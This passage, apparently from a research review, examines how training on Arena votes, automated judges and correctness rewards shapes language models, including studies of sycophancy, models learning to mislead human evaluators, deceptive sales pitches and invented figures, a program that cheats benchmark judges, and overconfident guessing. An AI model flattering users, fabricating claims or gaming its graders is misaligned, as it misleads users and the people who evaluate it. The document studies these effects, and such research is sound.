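### Separating length from accuracy

Traits tend to occur together. A long answer usually has room for more examples and structure, and it may come from a better model. When Findeis and colleagues call a trait "encouraged", they mean only that it correlates with winning.

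Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fit a single statistical model to 115,396 Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate the effect of each feature of an answer while holding the others fixed. The features include thirteen aspects of style, the identity of the AI model, and an accuracy score from 0 to 10 that another language model assigned to every answer.

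Accuracy mattered most, especially at the low end of the scale. When two answers were otherwise alike, one that scored 7 for accuracy beat one that scored 3 in 73% of votes, but a 10 beat a 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long, judging by the spread of lengths in the data) won 60%. By these estimates, a long answer that scored 7 would beat a perfect answer a third of its length slightly more than half the time. Voters punish serious errors, but a developer whose model is already fairly accurate could gain more votes by making its answers longer than by removing the remaining errors.

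Voters penalized hedging only slightly. An answer with tentative wording won about 47.5% of votes against an otherwise identical one, and a more assertive kind of hedging lowered the win rate by about half as much. Binary grading penalizes hedging much more. Users' tastes also varied so widely that, by the same estimates, more than a third of them like tentative answers.

Users disagreed about most other features of style too. An estimated 46% dislike emoji, and 42% prefer an answer without a table, although tables help on average. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, so longer answers are a safer way to win votes than any kind of decoration. The estimates also imply that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers errors, and some of it may reflect mistakes by the AI grader.

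None of this establishes what would happen if a developer changed only one trait. Regression can control only for what the researchers measured, and people choose whether to vote, perhaps doing so more often when they like an answer. An experiment could settle this by showing voters two versions of the same answer that differ only in length or tone.

For selection, however, a correlation can be enough, as the covariance formulas of Shapira and colleagues show. But the relevant correlation is among versions of a single model, or among its candidate answers during training, and Arena mostly compares models from different companies. Structured formatting might correlate with quality on Arena because the most capable companies also train for formatting, even if the two are unrelated among one company's variants. Probably only the developer has the data to check.

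### Agreement with the user

The claim that preference data teaches sycophancy comes mainly from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the company's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. They used a regression on these features to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

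Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As they optimised answers more strongly for its scores, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. People and preference models usually, but not always, chose a truthful correction over a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake.

The regression didn't separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes that distinction. The Meta researchers had a language model label each claim in a user's message as valid, contested, invalid and so on, then rate each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time.

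Their main measure is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. On Arena these shares were 28.4% and 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points, and in the rest the two answers were equally agreeable. Strength is calculated the same way apart from its scale, so agreeableness seems to matter about half as much as verbosity to Arena's voters. The next table gives the gap in percentage points for Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, a dataset that samples annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

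| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 8.6 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid, factual | 14.2 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | 11.5 | 15.1 | 3.1 |
| Contested, factual | 7.8 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | 19.6 | 14.7 | 3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | 12.1 | 11.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | 23.4 | 3.4 | −2.3 |

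Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since people like an answer that confirms a correct fact. The 23.4-point preference for agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Arena is more worrying. A user might, for example, defend having treated a friend badly. The figure may be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every category with more than 100 cases, and a category barely above that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. But contested moral claims show the same pattern, and on Arena the gap also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, however, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

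The differences between datasets fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement with mistakes they share. Unlike Arena's voters, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only played the part of a user, and their gap for invalid moral claims was 3.4 points. The datasets also differ in topics, instructions and the AI models that wrote the answers, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. That seems right for the average answer. They also warn that a model may learn to agree in general even if voters never reward a bad answer, because when most claims in a dataset are valid, people reward agreement for good reasons.

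Votes also capture only a choice between two answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instead asked people to rate a single assistant after talking with it. In their first study, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" version told to judge claims on their merits, two sycophantic versions, and one without added instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to change its answers to factual questions. By the end, 81.9% of the objective version's answers were correct, compared with 59.6% for the version without added instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

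Participants nevertheless liked the objective version least. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the uninstructed version. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the uninstructed one, though with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The instructions changed the assistant's warmth as well as its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement. If the pattern carries over to votes, a developer would lose votes by making its model blunter but gain few by adding flattery beyond the usual level.

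Even where preferences do favour agreement, a model may have acquired the habit earlier. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave three sycophancy tests to three open models at each stage of their training. After training on example answers but before training on preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is evidence against votes being the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't rule them out. Developers often generate example answers with existing chatbots, and those answers may pass on habits the chatbots learned from people's ratings.

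### Taking style out of the ranking

Leaderboard organisers have known for years that longer answers tend to score better, and they have tried to remove this effect by regression. An early attempt concerned AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests in which GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one it wrote itself. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers is 50% by definition. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it fell to 22.9% when they told the model to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

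Their correction explains the judge's verdicts with three terms:

probability of a win = logistic(model + length + request).

The model term measures how good the model is, the length term depends on how much longer its answer is than the standard one, and the request term accounts for differences in difficulty between requests. The logistic function turns the sum of these terms into a probability. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the standard ones.

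With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, climbed 20 places. The models that fell the most were open models trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. The correction also raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also prefer longer answers, so the correlation probably rose because GPT-4 Turbo's bias was stronger than theirs.

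The method estimates a separate length effect for each model, so it needs both long and short answers from that model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a model is always wordy, the regression can't reliably separate its wordiness from its quality.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) brought the same idea to Arena, which the LMSYS research group then ran. The ordinary Bradley-Terry regression explains each vote only by which two models answered. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The length term uses

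(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so that 20 extra words matter a good deal in a short answer and hardly at all in a long one. After rescaling to make the effects comparable, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on this scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, the length coefficient is worth about 43 Arena points, more than three times Claude Fable 5's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash in the 2026 snapshot. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so a good part of what looks like a taste for lists is a taste for long answers.

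The correction mostly changed the ranks below the very top. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. So the two small models had ranked above much larger ones partly because of how they presented their answers.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. After the controls, the coefficients for tone were small (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral) compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in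 the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Fradkin and colleagues likewise found that a positive tone earns only about one extra vote in a hundred when accuracy, length and model identity are held constant. Cheerful answers appear to win largely because of these other factors.

Corrections like these can take away credit that an answer deserved. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, as LMSYS acknowledges, so controlling for length may undervalue it. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality. The corrections also cover only what the organisers chose to measure, and none of the three includes agreement with the user or unwarranted confidence. A developer that competes on a corrected ranking therefore gains less from padding its answers, but as much as before from telling users that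 they are right.

### What automated judges prefer

Automated judges can fail more completely than voters. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every request. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval, even with the correction for length, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, another popular benchmark with an automated judge. This shows that an automated judge can rate a reply highly regardless of its content, but because the researchers designed the reply to mislead the judge, the result is evidence more about security than about the habits that ordinary training would reward.

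Judges also have biases when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences did not track more concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. A judge's instructions can add further bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that criteria such as empathy and supportiveness may lead a judge to reward agreement over correction.

Researchers can test judges by changing one trait at a time, an experiment that is missing for voters. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. He scored each judge by how often it preferred the markdown version minus how often it preferred the plain one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o only 0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two human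 annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

The judges agreed less about length. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models favoured the longer one, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. All five usually identified when a longer answer was more complete. Soumik used only 50 pairs for the padding test, so the smaller differences may be noise.

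Newer automated judges seem to penalize padding rather than reward it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, beyond what chance would explain, and at most 6 for the newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 models penalized it so much that all five sometimes rejected the better answer because it was padded.

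Other biases haven't faded. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone or adding an invented citation swayed the 2026 judges as much as the older ones. Part of the tone effect may be legitimate, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear. Cheaper judges could also bring old problems back. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of an explanation and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. The order of the answers biased all eight.

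The style that automated benchmarks select for depends on which model is the judge, and it can reverse when the organisers replace that model. A developer that trained for a judge's approval in 2024 would have had good reason to make its model wordier, whereas training for the approval of a judge from late 2026 would discourage padding.

The evidence on hedging is just as mixed. Ideally, a grader would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models trained on preferences commonly depart from this order by marking down expressions of uncertainty. But *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite in a widely used dataset of answers about pictures, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4V. Among pairs of answers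 similar in length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones. Training on those ratings would probably make a model's wording more cautious, whereas training with a typical reward model would make it more assertive.

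## Experiments that train models on approval

A preference among voters or judges changes a model's disposition only if training transfers that preference to the model. To test this, researchers have trained models on various forms of approval and compared them with copies that had different training or none.

### Learning from Arena votes

In an early experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward model to Arena votes. They used it to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. People with access to the story had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The share of answers they approved rose by 9.4 percentage points after the training, although the model was hardly any more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both times, people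 accepted 46.7% of its answers before the training and 70.2% after it. Two further set-ups, one with a reward model built for the task and one about programming, gave similar results.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and found that the model had little chance of answering correctly (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The stories average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the code cut them to fewer than 500, which left roughly 87% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether it was correct.

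Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-vote experiment with full stories and a newer Llama model that could reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward did not rise at accuracy's expense. The missing text was therefore not the only reason for the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two set-ups. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation.

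The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. But the two papers together suggest that training on votes is likely to go wrong when the model can't find the right answer or the voter can't recognise it, because the model can then earn approval only by sounding right. Arena's voters can't recognise the right answer whenever they ask about something they don't know and don't check the response.

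### Judges that value supportiveness

Training with an automated judge can teach a model to agree with users if the judge's instructions reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 40 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, with different judges. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded agreement anyway. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

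For each value, one copy of the model trained with a rubric that stressed the value and another with a rubric that stressed its opposite. Each copy wrote several answers to each request, the judge scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the average for that request more likely. The requests came from Arena and HH-RLHF.

After 1,000 training steps, the researchers gave every copy about 3,300 new messages written to tempt it into agreeing with something it should question. Copies whose rubrics stressed the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for copies whose rubrics suppressed them, a gap of 2.95 points. With a neutral judge the rate was 37.89%, so stressing the values added about 2 points and suppressing them removed about 1. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was widest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average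 gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, and was still growing at the end, so a longer run might have widened it.

The habit carried over to messages outside the training set, where a grader scored the answers under different instructions from the judge's. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. When they drew 20 values at random instead, some gaps were positive and others negative. A rubric can therefore teach agreement as a side effect, but the experiment gives no reason to think a typical rubric does.

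A product feature had a larger effect in the same paper. Placing a one-paragraph user profile before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 existing models, without further training.

### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran the experiment that most closely resembles competition. The title is their name for competitive success that comes with less safe and less honest behaviour. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches and social media posts. The models based each text on a source, such as a product description or a news article, and were instructed to stay faithful to it. For each source, the model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people each chose one, and the model was trained on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback,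 the model was also trained to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

The trained model then competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new sources, and GPT-4o checked both models' texts for harmful content. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 sampled texts.

The next table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. "Invented figures" are numbers that don't appear in the source. The paper calls these disinformation. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with a second simulated audience.

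| Task and harm | Model | Gain | Texts with the harm, before → after | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: deceptive claims | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections: invented figures | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +12% | +22% |
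| | Llama | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% | +8% | +17% |
| Social media: invented figures | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | −29% | −3% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +16% | −4% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% | +40% | +2% |

With the first audience, harm rose in nine of the ten rows, but often from a very low base. Qwen's 40% increase in deceptive sales claims amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Its increase in invented figures on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be chance. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7% more deceptive.

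Deception can't explain most of the winning either. Even if each of Llama's additional deceptive pitches had turned an even contest into a certain win, they would have contributed less than 0.2 points to the gain of 5.9, because they make up only about 0.3% of all pitches. Unless many pitches contained exaggerations too mild for GPT-4o to flag, the model won mostly by other means, and deception increased alongside them. The covariance formulas predict such an increase for any trait that is more common in winning answers, even if the trait doesn't cause the wins.

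The simulated audience is the weakest part of the design. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 people from short biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so any bias in that model could affect all 20 votes. For the second audience, El and Zou replaced the biographies with age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, but the harms changed. On average across both models and both training methods, populist language rose by 19% and deceptive sales claims by 18%, while invented figures in campaign speeches stayed level and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Which harmful behaviors a model learns seems to depend heavily on the audience.

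El and Zou checked one result with real people. Thirty-eight participants compared descriptions of 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly its simulated win rate. The significance test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made about 25, so the result is less certain than it looks. The participants shared the simulated audience's preference for the trained model's descriptions, but the study didn't test whether they liked the deceptive ones. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and can penalise fabrications.

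The training also involves little competition. It compares two drafts from the same model, and no rival model responds. This resembles variant selection more than a market, and the selection is weak, since the better of two random drafts is on average only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. El and Zou tested the models only on new examples of the same three writing tasks, so a model that exaggerates in its pitches may have learned to do so only in that kind of writing and still be honest in ordinary conversation.

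### Training for warmth

Approval might also spread a bad trait indirectly, by rewarding a pleasant manner that causes errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warm manner has this effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers, without using voters or judges in the training.

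On four sets of factual and medical questions, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, and the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Sycophancy in the strict sense accounts for only about a third of that 11-point gap. The rest is the general rise in errors, which occurred even when users stated no belief.

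Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' additional errors. The warm models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

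These controls leave two gaps. The cold style was direct as well as unemotional, and directness alone might make a model less likely to agree with mistakes. The researchers also compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals, so some of the others may have softened a correction and taught the model the error directly.

This is clear evidence that a change of manner can affect answers to questions unlike those in the training data. A developer that tracked only MMLU and GSM8K would have missed the effect in four of the five models. It is weaker evidence about benchmark competition, because a company could want a warm assistant for commercial reasons alone. Ibrahim and colleagues got similar, though smaller and less consistent, effects just by instructing three of the models to be warm. Arena may not push developers far toward warmth, since a positive tone in itself wins few extra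 votes there and the warm models' shorter answers would probably lose some.

### When the habit appears

If training on approval is the main source of sycophancy, it should appear or increase during that training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models from five families. Some had only been pretrained, and others had also been trained on example answers, preferences, or both.

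Counting how often a model changes its answer mixes up how firmly it held the answer and how far the user's suggestion moved it. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately on multiple-choice questions. A model's firmness is the gap

log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each option. The suggestion's *push* is the amount by which it shrinks this gap, and the model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A model that gives 80% to its own answer and 10% to the suggested one has a gap of 2.1, so a push of 1.5 leaves its answer unchanged. If the probabilities are 50% and 30%, the gap is 0.5 and the same push changes the answer.

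Training after pretraining widened the typical gap between a model's top answer and its runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty. As a result, when a question included a suggestion, released models changed their answers less often than their pretrained versions, even though the suggestions influenced them at least as much. A model can therefore change its answers less often because it favors them more strongly, including the wrong ones, while remaining just as open to influence.

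Two kinds of sycophancy had different origins. Every pretrained model deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Giving in to an objection mostly emerged in later training. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models abandoned at most a fifth of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held most loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead proposed a specific wrong answer, models with later training accepted it in 61% to 100% of cases.

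Models already gave in to objections after training on example answers, before preference training began, so the timing doesn't show that preferences are the cause. The habit then grew during preference training in the OLMo-2 family but shrank in Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues likewise found that most of the sycophancy they measured was present before preference training. They object to the usual explanation partly because it blames users for a trait that tends to benefit developers through extra engagement. Other researchers disagree about the timing, and Yao and colleagues cite one study in which giving in grew mainly during preference training.

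Comparing training stages can't show whether the data or the method caused a change, because both differ from one stage to the next. Even if flattery appears at an early stage, approval could still be its original source, because example answers can pass it on. The main tests covered only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used a single letter from each answer, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before replying. Still, the results are evidence against the simple account that preference training turns an honest model into a flatterer.

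### How far the missing leaderboard matters

None of these experiments trained a model to climb a public leaderboard, which is the main objection to all this evidence. Wen and colleagues came closest in their choice of reward, but their result has held up worst. Singh and colleagues also trained on Arena data, but they measured only scores. El and Zou's audience chooses between two texts much as Arena's voters do, but its members are simulated characters who pick products, candidates and posts.

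Experiments that use small models and strong rewards may exaggerate the effect. Model size is a reasonable concern for the experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues and by El and Zou, which used models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. A more capable model has more ways to win approval honestly, and when Chandna and colleagues gave a newer model the information it needed, training on approval made it more accurate. However, warmth training also raised error rates in GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so size doesn't protect against every side effect.

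The rewards were not obviously strong, either. El and Zou's models went through their training data once and learned from the better of two drafts. In the judge experiment, the gap was still widening when training stopped. Commercial training runs are much longer, so in that respect these experiments could understate the effect.

A more serious difference is that the experiments trained each model towards a single goal, with nothing to counter the side effects. Commercial developers reward correct answers and honesty as well as approval, and they can test for sycophancy before release. The experiments are therefore better evidence that training on approval can produce these traits than of how much of them remains in a released model.

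A more direct test would be to train two copies of a capable model on the same requests, one to win Arena votes and one to satisfy graders who check the facts. Researchers would then give both copies the same safety training and test them on unrelated conversations. An academic group could probably run a small version, since each of Chandna and colleagues' runs with full-length stories took about three days on eight A100 processors.

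## Experiments that train models on right answers

When models are rewarded for matching an answer key or passing automatic tests, rather than for winning someone's approval, the tone and length of their answers don't affect the reward. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a faulty program that passes its tests gets the same reward as one that works. The traits to look for in these models are therefore bluffing and test-gaming rather than flattery.

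Either trait could stay confined to tests. A model might learn a rule for tests, such as always committing to an answer when a question looks like an exam question, or it might learn a general habit of answering confidently when it is unsure, whoever is asking. Both earn the same reward in training, so researchers can tell them apart only by changing something that training held fixed, such as the kind of task, the look of the request, or the information the model has about its grader.

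### A reward that ignores confidence

The simplest reward for correctness works like binary grading, under which Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing scores better than abstaining. The reward is the same for "certainly 1847" and "perhaps 1847", so it doesn't directly favour certainty, but it also gives the model no incentive to express doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this reward with one that also scores confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

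R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by setting q equal to p, which gives a reward of p², and by choosing the answer with the highest p. Honesty about confidence therefore doesn't conflict with accuracy under the Brier score, but it can under other scoring rules. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0.

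The Brier reward still gives the model no incentive to abstain. If the model guesses with a 20% chance of being right and states 20% confidence, it receives an average reward of 0.04, while a non-answer that counts as wrong receives at most 0. The model therefore learns to guess and state its confidence accurately rather than abstain.

Damani and colleagues at MIT trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with each reward. One pair of copies was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so many questions lacked the evidence for an answer. The other pair was trained on Big-Math, a set of mathematics problems. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted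 by confidence. "Other tasks" are five or six question sets not used in training.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
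| Big-Math: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Big-Math: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Big-Math: correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training for correctness alone reduced calibration error on the trained task, but this improvement seems to come entirely from higher accuracy. A model that claimed complete certainty about every HotpotQA answer and got 63% right would have a calibration error of 0.37, which matches the table. The same calculation gives 0.46 for the other tasks, which also matches. The model was already badly overconfident before training, with an average confidence of about 93% on HotpotQA, judging by its accuracy and calibration error, and the correctness reward raised that to about 100%.

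That certainty carried over to arithmetic, science and trivia questions, which the HotpotQA training hadn't included and on which the model had barely improved. This looks more like a general tendency than one specific to a single test, although all the other tasks were also question sets with answer keys. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence didn't fix the problem, and reduced its calibration error on other tasks only from 0.46 to 0.39.

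*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found the same drift in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Training the model for correctness on mathematics problems raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers. The paper disagrees with Damani and colleagues about the remedy, reporting that existing calibration methods reduce accuracy. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a Brier-shaped penalty with a separate reward for abstaining, which the simpler formula lacks. Removing either part made the model less precise and less truthful on average across three question sets.

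### Questions that have no answer

Few users ask a model for a percentage, so a stated one is a rather artificial measure. In ordinary use, it matters more whether a model admits that it can't answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. In one of these last, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. An automated judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, decided whether the model abstained in each reply. Caveats and requests for clarification counted as abstaining.

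Researchers at Meta took two models trained to reason at length and compared them with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem they had made up. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had raised accuracy.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a correctness reward, because both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. Tülu 3, an open model family whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage, provides better evidence. Training on example answers and then on preferences made the model more willing to abstain in most situations. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct mathematics and for following checkable instructions, made it less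 willing to abstain. In this respect, training on preferences was better for honesty than training on right answers. One exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply after the training on example answers.

The datasets include medical cases, search queries and moral dilemmas, so the reasoning models' decline was not limited to exam problems. The models still detected the difficulty, since their written reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on that information.

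A prompt listing the situations that call for abstention also made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more, with little sign of excessive caution. Kirichenko and colleagues think such a prompt does not fix a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, but their evidence suggests that at least part of the problem is a readiness to commit to an answer, which instructions can weaken. When one reasoning model's thinking limit was raised from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another.

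### Confidence without an answer key

Overconfidence can also grow in training that uses no correctness reward. Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, largely through example answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three open models before and after instruction tuning on three multiple-choice tests. The study measured confidence by both the probability the model assigned to its answer and the percentage it stated when asked.

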